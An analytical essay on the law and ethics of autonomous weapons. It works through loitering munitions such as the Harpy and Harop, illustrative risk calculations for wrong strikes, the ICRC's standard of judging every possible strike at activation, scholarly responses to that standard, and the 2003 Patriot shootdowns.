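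If a radar switches off, the Harpy automatically aborts its attack. This protects whatever is near the radar for the moment, but the munition stays in the air. If the crew drives the radar to a village and switches it on again, the Harpy can attack there, at a site that nobody assessed. Only the loss of the signal triggers the abort, so the Harpy continues its dive if an ambulance stops beside a radar that is still transmitting.

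The enemy can also imitate a radar with a cheap transmitter. Striking a decoy in an empty field wastes one munition, but striking one on the roof of an apartment block could kill the residents for almost no military advantage. A commander cannot know where each decoy will be, but can learn from intelligence whether the enemy uses decoys and from engineers whether the seeker can distinguish them from real radars.

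### How the risk of a wrong strike grows with time

The figures in this example are invented. A munition searches for radars and strikes the first thing that fits its profile. On average, it encounters 0.8 real targets an hour, which are radars the commander would want it to strike. It also encounters 0.2 wrong matches an hour. These are things that fit the profile but that the commander would not want it to strike, such as a civilian radar with a similar signal or a decoy on an apartment block.

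Together, these rates give one match an hour. If matches occur at random and the rates stay constant, the chance that the munition has found no match after T hours is e^−T, and the chance that it has struck something is 1 − e^−T. One match in five is wrong, so the chance of a wrong strike is 0.2 × (1 − e^−T). This is about 17 per cent for a two-hour search and about 8 per cent for half an hour.

The shorter search more than halves the risk of a wrong strike, but only because the munition is less likely to strike anything. If it does strike, the chance that it hits the wrong target is 20 per cent in both cases. To destroy the same number of radars, a commander would need about 2.2 half-hour flights for every two-hour flight, and the expected number of wrong strikes would then be the same.

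The result changes if wrong matches become more frequent as the reconnaissance ages. This can happen as ships arrive in the harbour, the enemy sets up decoys, and radars move in among houses. Suppose the rate of wrong matches is 0.2 an hour at launch and rises steadily, to 0.4 after one hour and 0.6 after two, while the rate for real targets stays at 0.8. The chance of no strike after T hours is then e^−(T + 0.1T²). Summing the chances of each kind of strike over the flight gives the lower half of this table.

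| Wrong matches per hour | Search time | Real target struck | Wrong strike | No strike | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.2 | 2 hours | 69% | 17% | 14% | 20% |
| Constant at 0.2 | 30 minutes | 31% | 8% | 61% | 20% |
| Rising from 0.2 | 2 hours | 64% | 26% | 9% | 29% |
| Rising from 0.2 | 30 minutes | 31% | 10% | 59% | 23% |

When the information ages, shortening the search from two hours to half an hour reduces the total risk of a wrong strike from 26 to 10 per cent and the error rate per strike from 29 to 23 per cent. Two half-hour flights, each starting with fresh reconnaissance, would destroy nearly as many radars on average as one two-hour flight (0.62 against 0.64) and cause fewer wrong strikes (0.19 against 0.26). The second flight needs fresh reconnaissance because a munition launched later on the old information would start with a higher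 error rate.

As on the supply road, a larger share of strikes will be wrong if real targets become scarce. The Harpy can itself make them scarce, because crews who know that one is overhead may keep their radars off, which is part of the weapon's purpose. If that cuts real targets from 0.8 to 0.2 an hour while wrong matches stay at 0.2, half of all strikes will be wrong. The commander therefore needs an estimate of how the enemy will react to the weapon.

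### What limits on time, area and target profile can do

A time limit is the main protection against outdated information. The commander can base it on how long the reconnaissance will stay good enough, which may be much less time than the munition's fuel allows. If a civilian radar resembles a target from the first minute, a time limit does little except give the munition less time to find it.

Limiting the area helps most when the commander knows where wrong matches are likely. If real targets and wrong matches are spread evenly, halving the area halves both rates. In the example with constant rates, the two-hour risk of a wrong strike falls from 17 to about 13 per cent, but one strike in five is still wrong. If an airport accounts for three-quarters of the wrong matches and the boundary excludes it, only about 6 per cent of strikes are wrong, and the two-hour risk falls to about 5 per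 cent. Excluding the area around a hospital also keeps the munition from attacking a radar that later moves there, provided that it can locate a signal precisely enough to tell which side of the boundary the radar is on.

A narrower target profile reduces confusion between similar signals, but the munition may then ignore an enemy radar whose crew has changed its settings. The profile cannot stop the munition from attacking a real radar beside a hospital, because the signal is the same there as in a desert. It also cannot exclude a good decoy, which will pass any test based on the signal alone.

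If something happens that nobody foresaw, such as refugees camping beside a radar site, the commander needs someone to notice the danger in time and a radio link to recall the munition or stop its attack.

### The Harop and Mini Harpy: adding an operator

IAI's later munitions have such a link. According to The Aviationist, the Harop has a two-way data link with a range of about 200 kilometres, and cameras in place of the Harpy's radar seeker. It flies to its area by itself. An operator then watches the video, selects a target and orders the attack. SIPRI reports that the operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact and send the munition back to circling. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) lists the same nine hours of endurance, so the munition can search for just as long before an operator selects a target.

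The sources disagree on whether an operator always has to control the Harop's attack. SIPRI lists a fully autonomous mode, which users seem to reserve for attacks on air defences, while The Aviationist describes only attacks under an operator's control. Watts and Bode warn that public information about a munition's capabilities does not reveal the rules under which an army operates it. A commander should therefore find out which mode the crew will use that day rather than rely on the weapon's name.

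A camera lets an operator see a hospital beside a radar, but not everything that matters. In April 2016, Azerbaijani forces used Harops against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman, cited by Watts and Bode, said one hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. The Azerbaijani forces reportedly had an operator in control. An attacker can identify a bus on video but usually needs other intelligence to know who is inside.

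The smaller Mini Harpy has both a radar seeker and a camera. When the seeker detects a signal, the camera can turn towards the source so that the operator can inspect it before approving a strike. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) gives an endurance of one hour and a warhead of 7 kilograms, about half the Harpy's, so the search is shorter and the explosion smaller. Having the operator inspect the source seems the best answer to the problems of the hospital and the decoy, but the operator may have to rush. According to an IAI executive, the company designed the weapon for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time, and an operator who waits too long for a clear picture may lose the target.

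An enemy can also break the link. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, expect jamming and cyber-attacks to help push the United States towards weapons that need no operator. Jamming is most likely near the air defences that these munitions attack, so a commander who plans to rely on recall must know what the munition does when the link fails. If it keeps searching and may strike without approval, the commander should limit the time and area as strictly as for a weapon with no link.

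### Robert Work's seven principles

Robert Work was the US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, proposed seven rules for using such weapons in war. In short form:

1. A responsible human chain of command directs every use of the weapon and sets its objectives, rules of engagement and limits.
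2. Only humans decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill, and this includes activating an autonomous weapon.
3. Humans cannot transfer their responsibility for the use of force to a machine.
4. Whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon must have enough information about its performance, the target, the surroundings and the civilians there, and adequate training in its functions and limitations.
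5. Once a human has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within set limits of space and time.
6. A deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack satisfies the standard of human judgment. Supervision after that is optional and depends on the circumstances.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not performing as expected, and someone must investigate every unintended strike on non-combatants.

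The rules on command and responsibility fit the Harpy easily, because someone orders the launch and remains responsible when the munition dives four hours later. What that person must know is harder to determine. Work requires enough information for a valid judgment about "an attack on a specific target". But a Harpy's commander, like the one on the supply road, has only a category of target and a forecast, whether lawyers count the whole flight or each strike as the attack. Work does not state how good the forecast must be or how old the reconnaissance may be.

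For this weapon, his training requirement means that the commander should learn the endurance of the version in use, the contents of its signal library, which civilian radars resemble an entry, and what the munition does when a signal disappears or when it finds no target. The commander should also learn its destructive potential. Fifteen kilograms of explosive is a small warhead by military standards, but a radar may stand next to loaded missile launchers, and if these explode too, the damage could reach much farther.

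Work's case for optional supervision is strongest for weapons that act fast. He describes an American dispenser that releases 40 submunitions, called skeets, over a group of armoured vehicles. They strike within seconds, so requiring a human to approve each strike would mean needing 40 operators. He also fears that a general duty to supervise would push commanders back to less precise, unguided weapons.

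Neither point applies well to the Harpy. It searches for hours, and one operator can already supervise several Harops, directing one while the others circle. A commander who gave up the Harpy would not be left with only unguided bombs, since the Harop and the HARM are both guided.

Work's own history of American weapons also suggests that long searches need stricter treatment. The United States developed a munition called LOCAAS to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres), some 4,600 times the area that a SMArt submunition scans. It passed its tests, but defence officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended strikes was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. Work writes that a data link could have solved the problem but would have raised the cost and given the enemy something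 new to attack. SIPRI names technical problems, cost and the controversy over autonomous targeting as reasons for the cancellation.

Work's sixth rule allows for this, because it makes supervision depend on time and area. Supervision adds nothing for a shell that searches for ten seconds, but the rule could in practice require a working recall link for a seven-hour search over changing ground. However, the rule also assumes that the human has decided on a lawful attack, and when the search is long, it is uncertain at launch whether the eventual strike will be lawful.

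A commander has a duty to act on signs of trouble, but the lack of a link to the munition limits what the commander can do after launch. Suppose that, an hour after launching three Harpies, a commander learns that the signal library contains the signal of a civilian weather radar. Without a link, the commander cannot stop the three munitions and can only hold back the next launch and try to get the weather radar switched off. If a strike goes wrong, investigators will have little to examine, because the Harpy carries no camera and destroys itself. Before each launch, the unit must therefore save the current signal library, search area and reconnaissance picture for them.

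## The Red Cross standard: judge every possible strike before activation

Operators cannot recall a Harpy after launch, so everything that protects the patients beside a radar must be in place beforehand. In its position paper, the ICRC holds that when activating any autonomous weapon, even one with a recall link, a commander must assess whether each strike it might make would be lawful. The assessment must cover everyone and everything that might trigger a strike anywhere in the weapon's operating area while it is active, and "all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes in circumstances" between activation and strike.

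A commander who activates a munition at two o'clock to attack military trucks on the supply road has to ask what else looks like a military truck, and where the trucks might be when the munition finds them. A school that lets out at three matters if the munition searches until four, but not if the munition destroys itself at half past two.

This standard is the ICRC's reading of existing law and does not bind states. The paper also proposes new treaty rules that go further. A later version adds an executive summary and editorial updates to the ICRC's October 2025 text.

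### Why the judgement comes at activation

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that only people can apply the law of war, because states and armed groups are abstractions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough to make it lawful.

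Activation is the last point at which a person is certain to make a decision, because nobody has to act after it. The ICRC concludes that people must make their legal judgements by then, and that these judgements must cover everything that follows.

It also concludes that the attack begins at activation. The rules on distinction, proportionality and most precautions apply to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". The ICRC counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a person or object, even if it fires at that target several times. If a weapon is activated at two o'clock and destroys three trucks during the afternoon, it has carried out three attacks, all of which began at two o'clock.

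Sari reports that Boulanin and colleagues consider three other points at which an attack might begin: when the system starts comparing sensor readings with its profiles, when it identifies a potential target, and when it selects that target for force. On the supply road these might be 2:00, 2:19 and 2:20. If the attack begins at 2:00, the commander must finish the assessment by then, and the next twenty minutes are part of an attack that someone may have to cancel. If it begins at 2:20, those twenty minutes are still preparation, and the duty to verify the target continues through them, even if nobody is able to perform it.

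Under Amended Protocol II, rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine, and the ICRC cites this to support the earlier time. The comparison fits a munition without a communications link, but it is weaker for a supervised weapon, whose operator can still look at the truck at 2:19.

The conclusion about foresight is also easier to defend than the conclusion about timing, because it doesn't depend on when the attack begins. Planners assess an air raid days before the bombs fall, and nobody concludes that the attack began during planning. A court could decide that the attack on the farmer's truck began at 2:20 and still hold that the commander should have assessed it at 2:00.

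### Targets whose status stays stable

Because the commander must judge each strike before activating the weapon, the ICRC limits autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status will probably stay the same until the strike. A warship will still be a warship in three hours, but a hotel that houses troops tonight may house only tourists tomorrow, and a bridge may be a military objective only because enemy forces are about to cross it. To classify the bridge, someone has to interpret the enemy's intentions, which cannot be described as a pattern of sensor readings.

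This is why the ICRC wants to confine these weapons to military objectives by nature. Such objects are also usually easier to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature of an enemy submarine, but civilians may flee in the same model of utility truck that soldiers have taken over.

An object whose legal status is stable may still be hard to recognise. A lorry built for an army is arguably a military objective by nature, yet a farmer may own one with the same outline. The legal test also requires that destroying the target offer a definite military advantage at the time, and the target's nature does not settle that. A tank that its crew abandoned last month still has a tank's shape, but destroying it may achieve nothing. The ICRC concedes this by saying that advance classification works only "to some extent" even for objects that are military by nature.

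People fail the stability test most clearly. In one of the paper's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected from attack if the aim is to sell them, but a thief who is helping the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack for as long as that participation lasts. A sensor would register the same movements in both cases. The ICRC also warns that an army using swarms of autonomous weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury might break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

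The Red Cross finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It asks states to adopt a ban, but does not claim that existing law forbids every such use.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, thinks the problem of surrender is smaller than this. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, so the attacker does not have to guess intentions, and machines can reliably recognise someone who lays down a rifle and raises both hands. What an attacker should recognise also depends on the information available. Infantry clearing a trench can see who is wounded, but a pilot strafing it from a fast jet cannot, and the law does not require it. This is right about pilots, but an army chooses whether to send a jet, infantry or an autonomous weapon,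 and it may have to justify choosing the one that can detect least.

### Blind firing

The ICRC compares some uses of autonomous weapons to "blind firing". The ICRC means that users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do, and so cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects.

A weapon whose software keeps learning after activation may apply force in circumstances that the user never foresaw. If nobody can predict a weapon's effects even in normal use, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate by nature, which makes it unlawful everywhere. When learning changes how a weapon selects its targets, lawyers must review it again before anyone uses it.

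A normally predictable weapon can become unpredictable in particular conditions, so the user must understand what its sensors measure, what its target profile contains and what effects to expect at the place and time of use. This includes understanding the risk of errors, malfunctions and tampering, and how the weapon reacts to deception and other countermeasures. The ICRC compares this to what an aircrew must know about an ordinary guided bomb. If the bomb steers by GPS, false satellite signals may send it off course, and if it follows a laser, smoke may block the beam. On the supply road, a heat sensor that picks out a running engine at night may do so poorly at midday, when the sun has heated every parked vehicle.

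Wood gives a similar list of questions combatants should ask before using a weapon: what it does reliably, what it does badly, which civilian objects it is likely to strike, and in which situations. So a supporter and a critic of tighter regulation agree on much of what the training should contain. A commander needs to know what causes the weapon to strike, and its error rates measured in conditions like those of the mission.

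Wood and the ICRC disagree about the uncertainty that remains after such training. Wood asks whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission, and accepts that less predictable systems will be lawful for fewer missions. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm whose behaviour engineers can describe only as a range of probabilities. That objection would also apply to accepted weapons, because commanders already work with probabilities. Gunners know how widely their shells scatter, and the 1996 limits on scattered mines are failure rates. The better objection to a learning weapon is that its software may have changed since it was tested, so the test results may no longer describe it.

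### Proportionality for each strike and for the attack as a whole

At activation, the commander does not know which of several possible targets the weapon will find, so the ICRC requires every possible strike to be proportionate. In an invented example, a munition may find a radar at any of ten sites, all equally likely, and a reasonable commander would accept at most five civilian deaths to destroy it. At nine of the sites a strike would harm no civilians, and at the tenth it would be expected to kill 30. The average over the ten sites is three deaths, which is below the limit, but a strike at the tenth site would be disproportionate. The commander must therefore exclude that site from the search area or use a different weapon.

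A critic could reply that Article 57 refers to harm that "may be expected", and that the expected number of deaths for the launch as a whole is three. But the ICRC counts each strike as a separate attack, so the nine empty sites would not offset the harm to people living beside the tenth. The duty to take feasible precautions leads to the same result if the commander can easily draw the boundary to exclude that site.

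The ICRC sets no limit of time or distance on the indirect harm a commander must consider, as long as the harm is reasonably foreseeable. This makes strikes in cities especially hard to judge, since damage to one substation can affect people across a whole district.

States have long disagreed about how to measure military advantage, the other side of the comparison. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that it means the advantage of the attack as a whole rather than of isolated parts, and the US manual takes the same view. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, as long as the whole attack is a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise a commander could weigh the harm of any strike against the value of winning the war.

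Its example is an air force that launches loitering munitions at enemy radars as part of a complex attack on the enemy's air-defence system. Suppose four radars cover the route the bombers must fly. Destroying one achieves little if the other three still work, but destroying all four opens the route. When judging whether the strike on one radar is proportionate, the commander counts that strike's contribution to opening the route.

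If the same munitions spend a week searching a province for any radar, the strikes have no such connection, and each must be justified by the military advantage of destroying that one radar. Even in the air-defence example, the commander compares the military advantage with the expected civilian harm for each strike. The larger plan increases the advantage of destroying the radar beside the apartment block, but just as many residents are at risk.

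### Limits on time, area and number of strikes

According to the ICRC, a commander can make such an assessment only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. That number grows quickly with the number of permitted strikes. If a weapon can strike one of ten vehicles, there are ten possible outcomes. If it can strike three of them in turn, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible sequences. Each strike also changes the scene for the next, as drivers turn back and rescuers run towards the vehicle that was hit.

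Limiting the number has a precedent in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The convention exempts a weapon with several submunitions from its ban only if it carries fewer than ten, each designed to detect and engage a single object and equipped with electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. The German SMArt shell carries two.

The paper's proposals for a treaty go beyond its reading of existing law, as this comparison shows:

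| Subject | The ICRC's reading of existing law | The new rule it proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The user must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects | Ban weapons that do not allow this |
| Objects as targets | Whatever triggers a strike must be a military objective at that moment | Allow only military objectives by nature |
| People as targets | Use carries a significant risk of violations | Ban weapons designed or used to target people |
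| Civilians nearby | Expected harm must not be excessive, and users must take feasible precautions | Allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present |
| Time, area and number of strikes | Limits must be tight enough to allow an advance assessment | Write such limits into the treaty |
| Supervision | Users must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack | Require supervision and a means of deactivation as far as feasible, and otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

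The rule about civilians nearby would change the law most. The proposal on time and area is vaguer, because the ICRC gives no figures. A commander must judge from the traffic and the weapon whether, for example, two hours over 50 square kilometres is acceptable. That is reasonable for a general standard, since two hours over open sea is very different from two hours over a suburb, but it makes violations harder to identify than under the mine protocol, which sets limits of 30 and 120 days.

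### The duty to cancel or suspend, and the choice of another weapon

The commander's duties continue after a thorough assessment at two o'clock. Information must be kept up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The ICRC points out that orders given beforehand are not a sufficient precaution on their own, because attackers have a continuing duty to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. For the same reason, a self-deactivation timer is not enough by itself. A munition set to deactivate at four o'clock could still hit a family on the road at 2:20.

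Designers should therefore let the user monitor the situation, intervene and switch the weapon off in time. If this is not possible, the ICRC requires an effective self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism and a back-up that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose.

Jensen (2020), one of the ICRC's opponents, is stricter on this point. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, he denies that the law requires human judgement in selecting targets, but writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using either outside information or evidence they gather themselves. The Harpy can do this only in part, since it reacts to the loss of the radar's signal but cannot receive a message.

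Jensen also notes that nobody can call back a shell or many missiles after firing, and he quotes Horowitz and Scharre, who say this has been true of projectiles since the first rock thrown in anger. In practice, the duty to cancel an attack with a shell ends when the gun fires. That argument is much weaker for a munition that searches for hours, because there is time for the situation to change and for someone to notice.

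The ICRC thinks the law may require a commander, where feasible, to replace an autonomous weapon with one that lets a person stop the strike or allows time to warn civilians. For a radar near a hospital, that would favour a Harop over a Harpy, unless the enemy is likely to jam the Harop's link. The commander therefore has to know the alternatives as well as the weapon at hand.

The same duty can favour an autonomous weapon. Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians working inside and a few dozen people in the office building next door. In this example, up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the headquarters and might harm people next door. An armed quadcopter drone could instead search the building for people in uniform or carrying weapons. It sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for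 a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. The drone's highest expected civilian toll equals the bomb's lowest. Wood concludes that using the bomb would be illegal.

One objection is that the bomb's victims die because they are near a military target, whereas the drone singles out the cleaner with the mop. Wood answers that neither attacker is targeting civilians, because a person directs the bomb or the drone at the headquarters, knowing that some civilians inside will die. The example also has several features that the ICRC's standard demands, since the area is a single building, the search is presumably short, and the attacker knows how the weapon goes wrong.

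In this example, Wood expects the drone to kill every soldier in the building, but as it moves from room to room, some of them could drop their weapons, and others will be lying wounded. Unlike a bomb, the drone gives soldiers time to surrender, so it must be able to respond when they do. If engineers could build a drone that did, the ICRC's proposed ban would sometimes force attackers to use the more destructive weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher warned more generally in 2013 that a ban on autonomous weapons could forfeit systems that harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

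### Does the standard require more than reasonable foresight?

The ICRC writes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. No weapon could meet this test if it were taken literally. If each launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong strike, a wrong strike is possible every time, and an army that launches 500 munitions has a 39 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.999^500).

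The rest of the paper suggests a more modest meaning. The commander must consider only reasonably foreseeable changes, and the proposed treaty would require users to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". On this reading, the commander must consider every kind of object that might match the profile and every kind of place where a match might occur, as a reasonable commander would anyway, but need not rule out freak events.

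The word "ensure" is still a problem. Article 57's drafters rejected it for the duty to verify targets. The ICRC could reply that feasibility limits only the precautions, not the ban on directing attacks at civilians. But tribunals also judge compliance with that ban on the information the attacker had or should have had. A clearer wording would require the commander to have good grounds for expecting every foreseeable strike to be lawful. Whether a commander who lacked such grounds has committed a crime is a separate question.

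The difference matters on the supply road, where the ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate if civilian trucks could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon. If only five civilian trucks pass during each flight and the weapon wrongly matches 2 per cent of them, it will make an average of one wrong match every ten flights. The ICRC doesn't say whether that rate is high enough to make the attack indiscriminate. Wood finds that using an anti-tank weapon that might strike construction vehicles may still be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no available weapon discriminates better and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage.

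The ICRC treats foreseeable wrong matches as a failure of distinction, which no military advantage can excuse, while Wood weighs them as civilian harm under proportionality. Wood's approach is more convincing when errors are rare, because a rifle is not unlawful just because it occasionally misses. But with 200 civilian trucks on the road, nearly half of the weapon's matches are civilian. It is then hard to argue that anyone is directing the weapon at military trucks, and the ICRC's description fits, however valuable those trucks may be.

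Gunners already make the same kind of judgement that the ICRC requires, because they in effect judge every possible point of impact before they fire. Suppose a shell takes a minute to arrive, lands within 100 metres of the aim point, and can kill people up to 200 metres from where it bursts. The gunners have to consider everyone who might be within 300 metres of the aim point a minute later, an area of about 0.28 square kilometres.

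For the munition, the judgement covers far more ground and a much longer time. The munition also errs differently from a shell. A stray shell is not drawn to anything, so it hits a farmer's truck inside the circle only by bad luck, and a truck 10 kilometres away is in no danger. The munition flies towards whatever matches its profile, anywhere in its area, so its errors fall on the civilian objects that look most like targets. The commander needs to know which objects those are.

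The ICRC reads existing law as applying the same rule to autonomous weapons as to artillery, though the rule is much harder to satisfy with autonomous weapons. It also proposes allowing autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, a restriction that no general rule places on artillery.

### Must a person judge each target?

Boulanin and colleagues report that states accepted in 2019 that the law of war applies fully to all weapon systems, including autonomous ones. According to the ICRC, the states' expert group also called human judgement essential to lawful use that year, and 70 states stressed the need for appropriate human control, judgement and involvement in 2022. None of these statements specifies which judgements a person must make, or when.

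Boulanin and colleagues find two views of the law's purpose behind the vague wording. Some states and experts think the law regulates only effects, so an army may use any combination of people and machines whose expected or actual effects are lawful. Others think it also requires people to do the evaluating. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the law does not specify in general what type and degree of human involvement it requires. According to Sari, the United Nations experts' 2026 text can support either view.

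The ICRC is among those who require human evaluation, but it does not require a person to look at each target. Its standard lets a commander judge possible strikes in advance, without knowing which of them will happen. Lieblich and Benvenisti, whom Sari cites, take a stricter view and conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful because a machine cannot exercise the discretion that the law requires.

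Schmitt and Thurnher replied to Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They pointed out that humans are always involved with such a weapon, because people must program it and decide to use it in a particular place. They thought most of these weapons would be unlawful only if people used them in ways that break the ordinary rules. They overlooked the Harpy when they claimed that no such weapon had yet moved beyond the design stage.

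They also expect practical pressures to remove operators from the process. By one estimate, operating a single Predator drone took at least 55 people, and future combat may move too fast for people to follow. These pressures are reasons to let a weapon work unsupervised after activation, but they don't justify the commander knowing less beforehand. If anything, they make the commander's judgement before activation more important.

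Jensen examines Article 57 clause by clause and finds that it requires an analysis but does not say that a human must perform it. He would replace the "best application humanly possible" with the "best application possible", whether by a human or a machine. He also cites Merel Ekelhof's case of an F-16 pilot who attacks through bad weather without having seen the target or checked the intelligence. The pilot relies on the staff who approved the target and on the aircraft's computer. Such attacks are routine, so the law does not require the last person in the chain to examine the target.

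In Ekelhof's case, however, other people had examined the target before take-off, whereas nobody has examined the truck that a loitering munition will find at 2:20. Jensen's argument also depends on machines that can carry out the analysis, and he accepts that these may not exist yet. As long as a weapon cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, a person has to do it. If the weapon has no link, that person must do it before activation, as the ICRC requires.

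Sari makes the opposite objection, that activation is too early to judge a strike. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which means particular people and objects. Courts have read the law the same way. In a case about the Yugoslav shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, an international tribunal did not accept the bare claim that enemy troops might have been inside. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In another case, the tribunal's appeals judges refused to judge the lawfulness of attacks by the general character of the zones where they took place.

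At two o'clock, there is no particular truck to verify. Sari infers that the commander cannot yet complete verification or the other duties that depend on knowing the target, including proportionality. This leaves the ICRC with an awkward choice. If only people may make the legal determinations, the last step of verification never happens and every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe. If the weapon may take that step, then machines can make some legal determinations.

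Drawing on its own distinction between technical tasks and legal judgements, the ICRC could reply that confirming an object matches the profile is a technical task, and that the commander has already judged whether the weapon performs it well enough. Sari objects that matching a reading to a stored profile is partly technical and partly legal. This objection is more serious for some targets than others. When a Harpy matches a hostile radar's signal, people have already made the legal decision, but matching a truck's outline in effect settles whether the truck is military. The objection therefore barely weakens the ICRC's position if armies use these weapons only against distinctive military objects.

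On proportionality, the text of Article 57 supports the ICRC's position. It requires planners to refrain from deciding to launch an attack that may be expected to cause excessive harm, so they must forecast the harm before launch. They can still do this for ten possible sites, though less exactly than for one known site. If the rule did not apply until the weapon had chosen a target, it would bind the commander of a munition without a communications link only once the commander could no longer act.

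Sari tries to prevent this result by giving the planner three ways to comply after activation. The weapon can send its information to a person who makes the assessment, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. He acknowledges near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that present AI cannot apply it. Sending information to a person requires a data link, and breaking off requires a sensor that can detect civilians. The Harpy has neither, so its commander can only assess the possible strikes in advance and restrict the search until all of them are acceptable.

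For weapons that do have a link or better sensors, Sari's argument adds a question to the ICRC's standard: at two o'clock the commander should ask who might drive onto the road, and also who or what will check the truck at 2:20. If a person can feasibly make that check more reliably than the machine, Sari thinks the law requires the person to make it, other things being equal. If waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage and the machine is accurate enough, he would let the machine do the whole verification. The ICRC would still require a commander to judge beforehand that every strike the machine might approve would be lawful.

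## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and what they show about training

Having a person check each target gives little protection if the screen shows the wrong symbol and the person has a minute to decide. Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system were twice in roughly that position during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the system wrongly reported an incoming enemy missile. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

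A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station on a truck and several missile launchers. In Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage.

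### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". Software classifies the track by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it responds to an electronic challenge, and shows the result as a symbol on the crew's screen. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready is therefore an activated autonomous weapon, even if a crew is watching the screen.

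John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automatic fire made sense there because a nuclear war would have justified almost any risk of error. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies found its software too "brittle" for this, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations poorly. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

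That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Crews switched to automatic mode and shot down no friendly aircraft, although some reported close calls. Hawley thinks this made the Army complacent. It kept using automatic mode but gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

The same war showed what can happen when users don't know a system's limits. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a timing error that made the Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. A battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia ran its computer that long and failed to intercept a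 missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British inquiry's summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. it was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base. The Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

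The crew then challenged the track using IFF (identification friend or foe), in which the ground station sends a coded radio signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies. The Tornado did not reply. Its transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen about it. IFF can confirm a friend, but silence may come from an enemy, a friend with broken equipment, or a civil aircraft whose transponder has failed.

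The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. They had followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to defend themselves against such missiles. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The software could classify a descending jet as a missile because its criteria were broad enough to cover the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for its return, but the planners who wrote that procedure had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

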